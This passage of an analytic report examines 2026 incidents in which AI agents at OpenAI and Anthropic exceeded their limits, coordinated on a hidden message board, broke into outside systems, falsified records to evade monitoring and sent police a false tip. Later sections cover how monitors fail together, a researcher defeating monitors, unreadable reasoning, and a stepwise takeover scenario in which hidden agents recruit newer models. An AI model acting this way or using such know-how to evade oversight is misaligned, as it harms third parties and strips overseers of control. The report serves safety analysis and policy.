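Consumer agents could create a similar dependence among customers. If millions of people use a few assistants built on a few models, those assistants might all respond to a change in interest rates by moving cash in the same direction on the same day. Apollo's economist worries mainly about the slow loss of cheap deposits that banks use to fund lending, but a sudden movement would give a bank far less time to replace the money. Checking whether each agent had permission wouldn't detect the problem, because every transfer could be what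 its owner wanted. Supervisors would need to know how many customers at different banks rely on the same agent.

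## Do reporting channels bring problems to light early enough?

Bank supervisors, hacked companies and managers with authority to halt a test can act only on problems they hear about. In several of the 2026 incidents, an agent or an employee noticed something wrong well before anyone with the power to act understood it. A warning may have to pass from an agent to a person, from staff to a decision-maker, from a developer to a victim, or from a company to a public authority or outside investigator.

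### Can an agent call for help?

On 12 May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI couldn't get a file it needed from a protein database. A member of staff might have fixed this ordinary fault quickly, but the agent instead left a note for other agents on a shared software server, asking whoever found it to upload the file. OpenAI identifies the note as the first post on what became the agents' message board.

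Wijk and colleagues found that in July, too, the agents seldom considered calling a human. One agent declined to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI eventually found the others through a monitoring alert. An agent that refuses to join an attack also has to tell someone about it to protect outsiders from the other agents.

Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack on a company's application once it identified the application as real. But Anthropic learned of the attack only when it searched its records in July, so the affected company lost the chance to check its systems straight away.

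The early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose abort command didn't work, tried eight times to stop before it broke into a third party's systems. Simple software could have counted those attempts and raised an alarm, but Anthropic didn't find the case until August. The faulty command doesn't fully excuse the model, which could have done nothing further after deciding to stop.

To stop and report, an agent needs a command that ends the run even when the rest of the software is faulty. It also needs somewhere to send a message, and a person or monitor who will read it in time. Its instructions should make clear that it may report a problem, because an agent told to finish a job alone may treat asking for help as failure.

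Training matters too, because an agent is unlikely to report honestly if training doesn't reward it for doing so. OpenAI plans to train its models to be more honest about their actions and failures. Models can learn to report, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments.

Developers may also discourage agents from speaking up because constant questions are annoying. Anthropic's penalty for unnecessary questions may have made Mythos 5 more pleasant to use, but it is very unlikely to have encouraged the model to ask necessary ones.

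Even a good reporting channel works only if the agent recognises that something is wrong. Mythos 5 had convinced itself that the internet was simulated, so it would have seen nothing to report. Questioning an agent afterwards is also unreliable. Anthropic found that its internal research model acknowledged its biased reasoning when asked, while Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers. A reporting channel would probably help most with agents that are stuck or confused, and least with those that have found a justification for carrying on.

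### What OpenAI's staff noticed

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem early, starting with the internal team that noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project also used exposed login tokens to create files and a small application on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but its agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

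The staff who answered the alert on 27 June learned even more. Before they let the hacking test continue, they established that agents were using the software server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. Two weeks later, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server.

The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped this when testing resumed on 7 July, so the knowledge doesn't seem to have spread far.

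OpenAI's explanation is that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is plausible, because scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test, and a security engineer may not know that an alignment researcher would find conversations between separate agents alarming. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

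California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a harsher view. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" because it put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The published facts don't settle the company's motive. Confusion over categories explains the decision of 27 June fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation for restarting the tests in July, when staff already knew that agents had seized administrator control of a server.

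OpenAI did report one problem promptly. On 6 July, the day after taking the server offline, it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw that agents had used. Software companies have a well-established routine for reporting security flaws to one another, but OpenAI had no equally clear routine for a team that saw agents exchanging messages they weren't supposed to.

OpenAI is now writing a protocol that will list the kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round another company's security. It will also specify which teams must take part and who can stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. These rules should help, because the first person to see a warning will no longer have to judge its importance alone. But they depend on employees feeling safe to raise an alarm, and in October three of OpenAI's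 safety staff said that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

### The October dismissals

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissal on 1 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had also helped lead the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring.

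Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information to the press about how hard the Astra models are to monitor.

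OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the letter. METR declined to comment.

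Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear at the time. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't check either account. Both accounts could be partly right, since a researcher can raise sound safety concerns and still mishandle a confidential document. The letter doesn't claim that OpenAI fired anyone for warning about the agents before the attack.

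The dismissals can discourage reporting even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three, because researchers who think they could lose their jobs for talking to METR will talk to it less. The letter asks the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This would be a small burden for OpenAI, and it would help whether or not the dismissals were justified.

### When the victims found out

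Hugging Face itself discovered the attack and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI recognised its own role. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by then.

Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI solve the case. When the two companies compared credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face added that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's software server and the outside account where the agents had stored files. Each company had evidence that the other needed. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted it as a customer, a fuller conversation then might have solved the case three days earlier.

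OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after recognising its role. Nearly all the delay came before OpenAI recognised its role, so faster public disclosure after that would have made little difference. OpenAI also had to warn other organisations, and NPR reports that it has spent recent months reviewing its agents' activity and notifying organisations whose systems the agents affected.

The organisations that Claude entered fared worse. The target in the Opus 4.7 case may have waited three or four months to hear of the intrusion, and the third party in the Opus 4.6 case waited about seven months. A company that hears late can still replace a stolen password, though it may be too late to prevent misuse. Deleted records, as in the Opus 4.7 case, can be a bigger problem because some companies keep backups for only a few weeks.

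The Philadelphia police called the 81-day delay in telling them about Claude's false tip "unacceptable", according to press reports. The tip did no harm, but a false sighting in a murder case could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police had little chance of discovering that the tip came from an AI agent, since nothing requires agents' tips to be distinguishable from human ones.

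A developer can tell victims at once which account or system its agent reached, and explain why the agent attacked them when it knows. Victims can start protecting themselves before they know the reason. The explanation may benefit from more time. Anthropic wanted to publish its first findings quickly, and they omitted one incident and were too favorable to its models.

### What the law requires

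*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares laws passed by California, New York and Illinois on reporting incidents involving the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows it in many respects but doesn't take effect until January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

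| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Much the same as in California | A "serious incident", such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
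| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Which staff have protection | Those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents | No special protection in the act | Those who report breaches, under general EU whistleblower law |

New York's law came too late to cover any of the summer's incidents. California's was in force, but Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet its reporting threshold. Nobody was known to have died or been injured. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, which is closer to what OpenAI's agents attempted when they falsified records. But that provision applies only if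 the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

On the same reading, the law would not cover the Claude incidents either, because none of them is known to have hurt anyone. The police tip is even further from the threshold, and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be too small a model for the law to cover at all.

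How the European rules apply is less clear. A court might regard the theft of data and credentials as serious harm to property, and the voluntary code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act's rules mainly cover models that a company has put on the market. The research model behind most of the activity was not on sale, although GPT-5.6 Sol was.

Laws like these require a report once people have been hurt, but the 2026 incidents were mostly near misses. A report is most useful after a near miss, because the authorities can still warn others. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had wanted a broader law in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener now says the narrower approach was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed even SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen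 SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A lower threshold might bring officials more trivial reports than they could handle. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the state's main design choices, but also urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The known numbers don't look overwhelming. In May, METR published 44 cases in which agents at major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An office could read 80 reports a year, though a duty to report every minor overstep might produce thousands.

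That figure came out of an investigation, not a routine report. The attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI for information, and alleges that the company replied mainly with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint, which relies on laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, also alleges further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information. No court has yet ruled on these claims, but if they are accurate, they are strong evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves out a great deal.

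Shorter deadlines would probably have made less difference than a lower threshold for reporting. California's deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after recognising it, and Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them. Both would have met a 15-day limit, even though some victims had already waited months. For problems to be reported sooner, a law would have to make companies look for them, or require reports of early signs such as the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

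### Who can safely speak up?

California also tried to protect employees who warn about dangerous AI, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed which employees it protects. The law covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who answers a security alert at night might not, even though such engineers knew more about the agents on 27 June than OpenAI's leaders did.

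The law also limits what employees can report and to whom. It protects those who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, if they reasonably believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list, so even if Korbak's account of his dismissal is entirely correct, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect him for talking to METR. California's general whistleblower law covers far more employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and ignoring a message board for AI agents may not be illegal.

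This leaves the largest gap for early signs like those in May and June, when staff saw behaviour that was strange and worrying but hadn't yet hurt anyone and didn't obviously break a law. Employees in that position depend on their company's own policies, so it matters whether OpenAI's were as clear as the company says.

### How independent was the OpenAI inquiry?

METR wants companies to systematically record incidents in which agents misbehave, and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants those researchers to establish how the agent behaved, which safeguards were active, whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's proposed fix would work. They would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigations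 would also retrain models without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues could describe in detail what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but they couldn't establish which part of training caused the behavior because they didn't have access to the research model.

There is a fairly good case that the inquiry was independent in its findings. The investigators took no payment, published conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI, and wrote their account without seeing OpenAI's own account.

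However, OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could answer. Their agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. Wijk and colleagues also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's technical report. As a result, almost everything the public knows about the missed warnings of May and June comes from OpenAI, which missed them, and from a state that is suing OpenAI.

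An air accident investigator would face the same difficulty if the airline let them examine the pilot's decisions but not its own maintenance. The findings about the pilot might be excellent, but the inquiry would not cover the airline's conduct. METR openly acknowledged this limit, and it has argued that a narrow first investigation can give the public basic facts during the weeks or months a full one takes. That is a reasonable defence of the OpenAI inquiry as a first step, but a poor one if no fuller investigation follows.

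Anthropic has agreed to more generous terms for the investigation of its four incidents. METR has an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and may read records from outside the period of the attacks. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and the company says it still intends to provide this.

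Continuing access could let outside evaluators raise a problem early, which an inquiry after the event can't do. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in May might have recognised the significance of the message board, and could have told someone senior without worrying about a job at the company. But evaluators who depend on a company's permission also have a reason to be cautious, because the company can withdraw it. METR has no legal power to enter OpenAI or Anthropic. California's attorney general can legally demand documents, but says that OpenAI has handed over very little.

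## Do several imperfect controls add up to a reliable one as agents improve?

Every control described so far has let harmful actions through at some point. Companies therefore practise defence in depth, which means using several controls so that one failure does not lead to harm. If training doesn't restrain an agent, a filter may block its action, and if the filter misses it, a monitor may catch it. This works well when the controls fail for different reasons, but an action that gets past one control will probably get past the next if both fail for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

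### A fictional company with three controls

Suppose a company puts three controls between its agents and some harmful act, and each control misses 10% of attempts. (The company and its numbers are invented.) If the controls fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

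Now suppose the controls share weaknesses. The first still misses 10% of attempts, but each later control misses half of what the one before it missed. The joint rate becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises to about 92%.

Testing each control separately wouldn't reveal the difference. The second control can miss half of the attempts that got past the first and still miss only 10% overall, because it does better on the attempts the first one catches. The company might then wrongly multiply the three controls' miss rates together. To get the true figure, it would have to put the same attempts through all three controls and count how many got past them all. The developers' published tests mostly cover one control at a time.

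Adding another control of the same kind doesn't help much. A fourth control that also missed half of what reached it would lower the chance of any success only from 92% to about 72%. Stopping the agents after the first alarm helps far more. The example assumes that the agents make all 100 attempts even if some are caught. If they made them one after another and the company halted everything the first time a control caught an attempt, the chance of any success would fall to 2.5%, even with the shared weaknesses. Few companies could do exactly this, because attempts overlap and false alarms are common.

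The chance that at least one attempt succeeds also grows with the number of attempts. Even if the controls were fully independent and together missed only one attempt in 1,000, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A miss rate that is acceptable for a few agents may therefore be too high for a large workforce of them.

Real attempts aren't independent of one another either. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. About 700 of them, or 7%, joined the attack, but their decisions weren't independent, because any agent on the message board could use what another had discovered. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worries in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that agents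 coordinate better than people and are much faster. If agents learn from each other's failures, the hundredth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first, and assuming a fixed miss rate makes the controls look better than they are.

### What makes controls fail together

The fact that the work was a hacking test weakened several nominally separate controls in the 2026 incidents. For that reason, OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, and the on-call team let the agents continue after the June alert. Anthropic's automatic check allowed nearly everything its internal research model did because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the classifiers that might have caught it were off.

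A single false belief can weaken more than one control. Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, which undid much of the restraint it had learned in training. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitor on the record, the monitor accepted the same conclusion.

Shared software is a more familiar reason for controls to fail together. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they all depended on one internal server, so agents that controlled the server could get around the separation. A monitor that runs on the same computers as the agents it watches could fail along with the sandbox.

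Another cause is that the agent and its reviewer may be similar models. A reviewer trained on much the same data as the agent may find the same bad excuse convincing. An obvious remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer, but that model may be less capable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model carried out a software task, sometimes while pursuing a second task, and another model had to detect the second task. Detection depended on the monitor's strength relative to the agent's. A developer's strongest monitor is often closely related to the agent, so the developer may have to choose between a capable reviewer and an independent one.

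Models from other companies could help. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the Hugging Face investigators, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the attack strengthens the case for having many kinds of models, because an independently trained one is more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra describes the alternative as "millions of copies of two dudes", meaning the agents of the two leading companies. But independently trained models may still make the same mistakes, since companies use similar methods and much of the same public text.

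Finally, one team may control several safeguards. Before its July tests, AISI decided to allow open internet access, switch off the classifiers and run the exercise without its own monitor. It based all three decisions on a judgement about risk that it had made with earlier models. The alert that ended the tests came from general security monitoring, which didn't depend on that judgement.

Developers can also accidentally create a common cause of failure when they use a monitor to clean up training. Cotra warns that even just discarding the runs in which the monitor caught cheating can favour the cheating it missed, as penalising those runs can. She would rather developers fix the broken tasks and perhaps return to a version of the model from before the problem began.

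Some evidence suggests that layered controls can compensate for each other's weaknesses. In Anthropic's tests on its first three incidents, the automatic check did badly on the internal research model and the offline monitor did badly on Mythos 5, but each did much better on the case where the other did badly. The two controls therefore didn't have all the same weaknesses, but three records are too few to estimate how often one would compensate for the other.

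### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the broadest outside attempt to judge how such controls work together. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

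METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR's evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own experience.

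METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds, either to finish the work or to appear to finish it. But it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. Its evidence came mainly from real incidents, including cheating in its own evaluations, and it put little weight on tests of a model's inclination to misbehave or on staged demonstrations of misalignment.

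The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and they could fail. Nobody knows how many harmful actions they missed, so their catch rate is unknown. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher took the place of an AI model inside Anthropic and defeated the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

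METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Much of the reassurance in this conclusion depends on models having had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Monitors and the people who investigate afterwards both read that reasoning, so monitoring and investigation would weaken at the same time if it became unreadable. At the Senate hearing that Liu describes, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form humans couldn't clearly interpret. He answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen reasoning in one OpenAI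 model that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. METR's finding suggests that such reasoning was still readable enough to be useful early in 2026, but it doesn't show that this will be true of later models.

The assessment was more independent than most. The companies couldn't veto the public report, and METR published conclusions unfavourable to them. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information, and each could redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered greatly to its conclusions. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided comparing companies. These terms make the report a poor guide to which company had the weakest controls, but they are less damaging to the overall conclusion,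 which METR stands by.

### After March

The Hugging Face attack came less than four months after METR's assessment period ended and supports the conclusion fairly well. Agents worked together for days without permission, but lost their access once OpenAI recognised what was happening and made stopping them a priority. The attack wasn't quite a rogue deployment, because people had launched each agent and set its budget. Cotra thinks the agents would probably have launched more copies of themselves if they had found an easy way to do it.

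The attack also doesn't show how well companies would do against agents that were hiding from them. The agents barely thought about people, which Cotra considers one of the most comforting facts about the case, but she thinks the comfort is fragile. If the paper the agents read about their test had described human reviewers instead of an automatic grader, she thinks they would probably have planned just as ambitiously around people. This is a guess, but nothing about the agents' abilities rules it out.

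METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. Its more recent publications are narrower. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

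An early-warning threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model crosses it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company that can't measure an agent's abilities will also find it hard to know whether its controls are still strong enough.

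### Cotra and Christiano on takeover

Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives would be much more capable in six months. She told Patel that unless security improved dramatically, agents would quite likely be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment within six months, if they couldn't already.

She then describes how this could lead to a takeover. A few hundred or a few thousand hidden agents get access to a company's computers. As the company trains new models, the hidden agents recruit them or influence their training. Meanwhile, staff hand over more of the research to AI, and eventually the hidden group controls the company's AI development. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same models.

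The six-month forecast covers only the first step, and only what agents could do, not what they will do. The later steps require agents to keep a shared aim across several generations of models without anyone noticing. Cotra argues that people could easily overlook the signs, because AI reviewers already make so many careless mistakes that a deliberate one wouldn't stand out. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that motives like those in July will persist. If developers stop rewarding cheating and the next models don't share those motives, greater skill is much less dangerous.

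Paul Christiano is more worried about speed. He runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training models from human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gives these forecasts as a private citizen. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and one person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the American military.

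In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of humans losing control of AI over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If nearly all the risk comes through superintelligence, his figures imply a chance well over 30% that humans would lose control if it arrived. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead at full speed.

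Someone who expects slower progress could therefore accept most of Christiano's reasoning about control but reject the 10%. Other forecasters disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They also disagree about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem to treat people well.

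Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Four approaches with even odds would all fail only about 6% of the time if their failures were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. A superintelligent model that understood its developers well might defeat all four for the same reason, and the developers would have little chance to repair the controls afterwards.

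Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano expects the companies to need at least months, and possibly 6 to 12, to fix their security against theft. If Cotra is right about the next six months, agents could become able to hide inside a company before the companies finish that work. But these are two people's estimates of different things, and neither is based on a measured trend.

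### Developers who expect their safeguards to improve

Anthropic and OpenAI have a more hopeful case, which is that faulty controls can be repaired. Each company found faults in its training and monitoring, made changes and reported better results in later models, such as fewer attempts to leave the sandbox. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies have also reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. On this view, the incidents were damaging but useful tests, and each generation of controls should be stronger than the last.

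The argument assumes that controls improve at least as fast as agents, and that developers discover their mistakes before an agent does something they can't undo. The first assumption is plausible for faults a company already knows about. The second is harder to defend, since Anthropic rated Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low before the incidents came to light. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests mean a model is safer, or only that training has taught it to do well on the tests.

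Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, thinks controls are falling behind agents' abilities. He cites a task in which Claude made the code for training a small model 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by September, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures measure ability, and he offers no equally precise measure of how far monitoring has fallen behind. But the research figure also matters for controls, because an agent that leads research needs more access and gets less supervision than one that fixes a single piece of code.

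Not every developer accepts the hopeful case. According to Cotra, several industry leaders now think the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. They may still believe their controls can keep pace, but only if they have more time.

### Security practitioners and solvable failures

Security practitioners tend to see these problems as familiar. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the Senate hearing that AI wasn't necessarily inventing new attacks on such systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". In his example, an attacker's AI system singled out the network that runs the equipment at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed the defaults. Ross McKerchar of Sophos draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's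 incidents.

The Monterrey case shows why an old control can still stop a much faster attacker. If a system no longer has a default password, an agent can't get in by trying a list of them, however fast it works. Some controls, like this one, don't weaken gradually as agents improve and don't share an AI reviewer's blind spots. Adding such a control to a set of AI monitors is likely to help more than adding another monitor.

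This position depends on attackers continuing to rely on known weaknesses and on organisations repairing them. AISI's hardest network test casts doubt on the first assumption, since the GPT-6 Astra models did original security research to get through. Gaudette himself notes that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly, which casts doubt on the second. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, expects the combination of capable models and gaps in control to lead to more significant incidents.

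The practitioners' evidence is also mostly about attackers outside the network, while Cotra and Christiano worry about agents inside AI companies. Those agents have legitimate access and increasingly build and check the next model. Good basic security still limits the damage they can cause, but the company also has to know what they are trying to do.

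## What should be deployed now, and under what limits?

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to anyone who pays $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, through whatever accounts its user connects. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced his company was delaying its next model to work on safety. Both companies' agents had broken into other people's systems during the year, and neither company claims to have fully fixed the problem.

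There are four broad policies for deciding what to deploy:

- deploy agents widely and correct problems as they appear
- deploy them with narrow permissions
- release them only on evidence that their controls work
- delay the development of more capable ones

Companies can combine these policies, and most do.

### Deploy and correct

Real users find problems that testers don't think of. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. No laboratory can imitate that many people's inboxes and shopping habits. It is also better to first discover a harmful behaviour in a fairly weak agent than in a much more capable one.

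In October, a Politico podcast asked Sam Altman how his view of new AI rules differed from Amodei's. He replied that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* that Altman was rejecting restrictions severe enough to prevent every major hack and scam. He thought people would do far more good than harm with AI, and that shutting them out of it would also be harmful. He would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not catastrophic ones. Sunil (2026) adds in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* that he counted a serious loss of control to AI as catastrophic.

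In context, this was an argument for light regulation, and Altman's examples were mostly of people misusing AI. It fits agents that exceed their task less well. The Hugging Face attack was a major hack and also, for several days, a loss of control, so it is hard to say on which side of Altman's line it falls. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible. A company can't know that a risk is bounded if it doesn't know what its agents are doing.

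Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" making this decision for everybody else. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, interpreted Altman as telling the public to put up with harm so that AI companies could become rich and powerful. Both replies point to the main drawback of deploying first, though neither shows that Altman is wrong about the benefits. Some of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the agent, and correction may come too late for them, as it did for the companies that learned only months later that Claude had entered their systems.

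### Deploy with narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do even if nobody can predict how it will misbehave. Anthropic's decision in October to suspend live internet access for its internal evaluations is an extreme example. Without that access, Claude can't use an online form to send the police another false tip during an evaluation, so the company doesn't have to work out whether it would.

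Anthropic had already asked outside organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models to limit network access. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model itself, and the testers must check this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each challenge is solvable.

The main drawback of restricting agents is that it makes them less useful. A shopping agent can't shop without internet access, for example. People connect their accounts to Dots or Muse because they want the agent to act, so they have a reason to loosen any restriction that gets in the way, and they may do so without much thought. Permissions also depend on the software that enforces them. In July, OpenAI's agents got internet access they weren't supposed to have.

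### Release only on evidence

Under the first two policies, somebody has to show that an agent is dangerous before it loses access. A rule based on evidence would require the developer to show that its controls work. Aviation works this way, and Amodei argues for a similar system for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A regulator could require tests and audits, and could block or reverse a release that failed them. The case for this is good because the developer knows most about the model and profits from selling it, while someone whose server it attacks has no chance to inspect it first.

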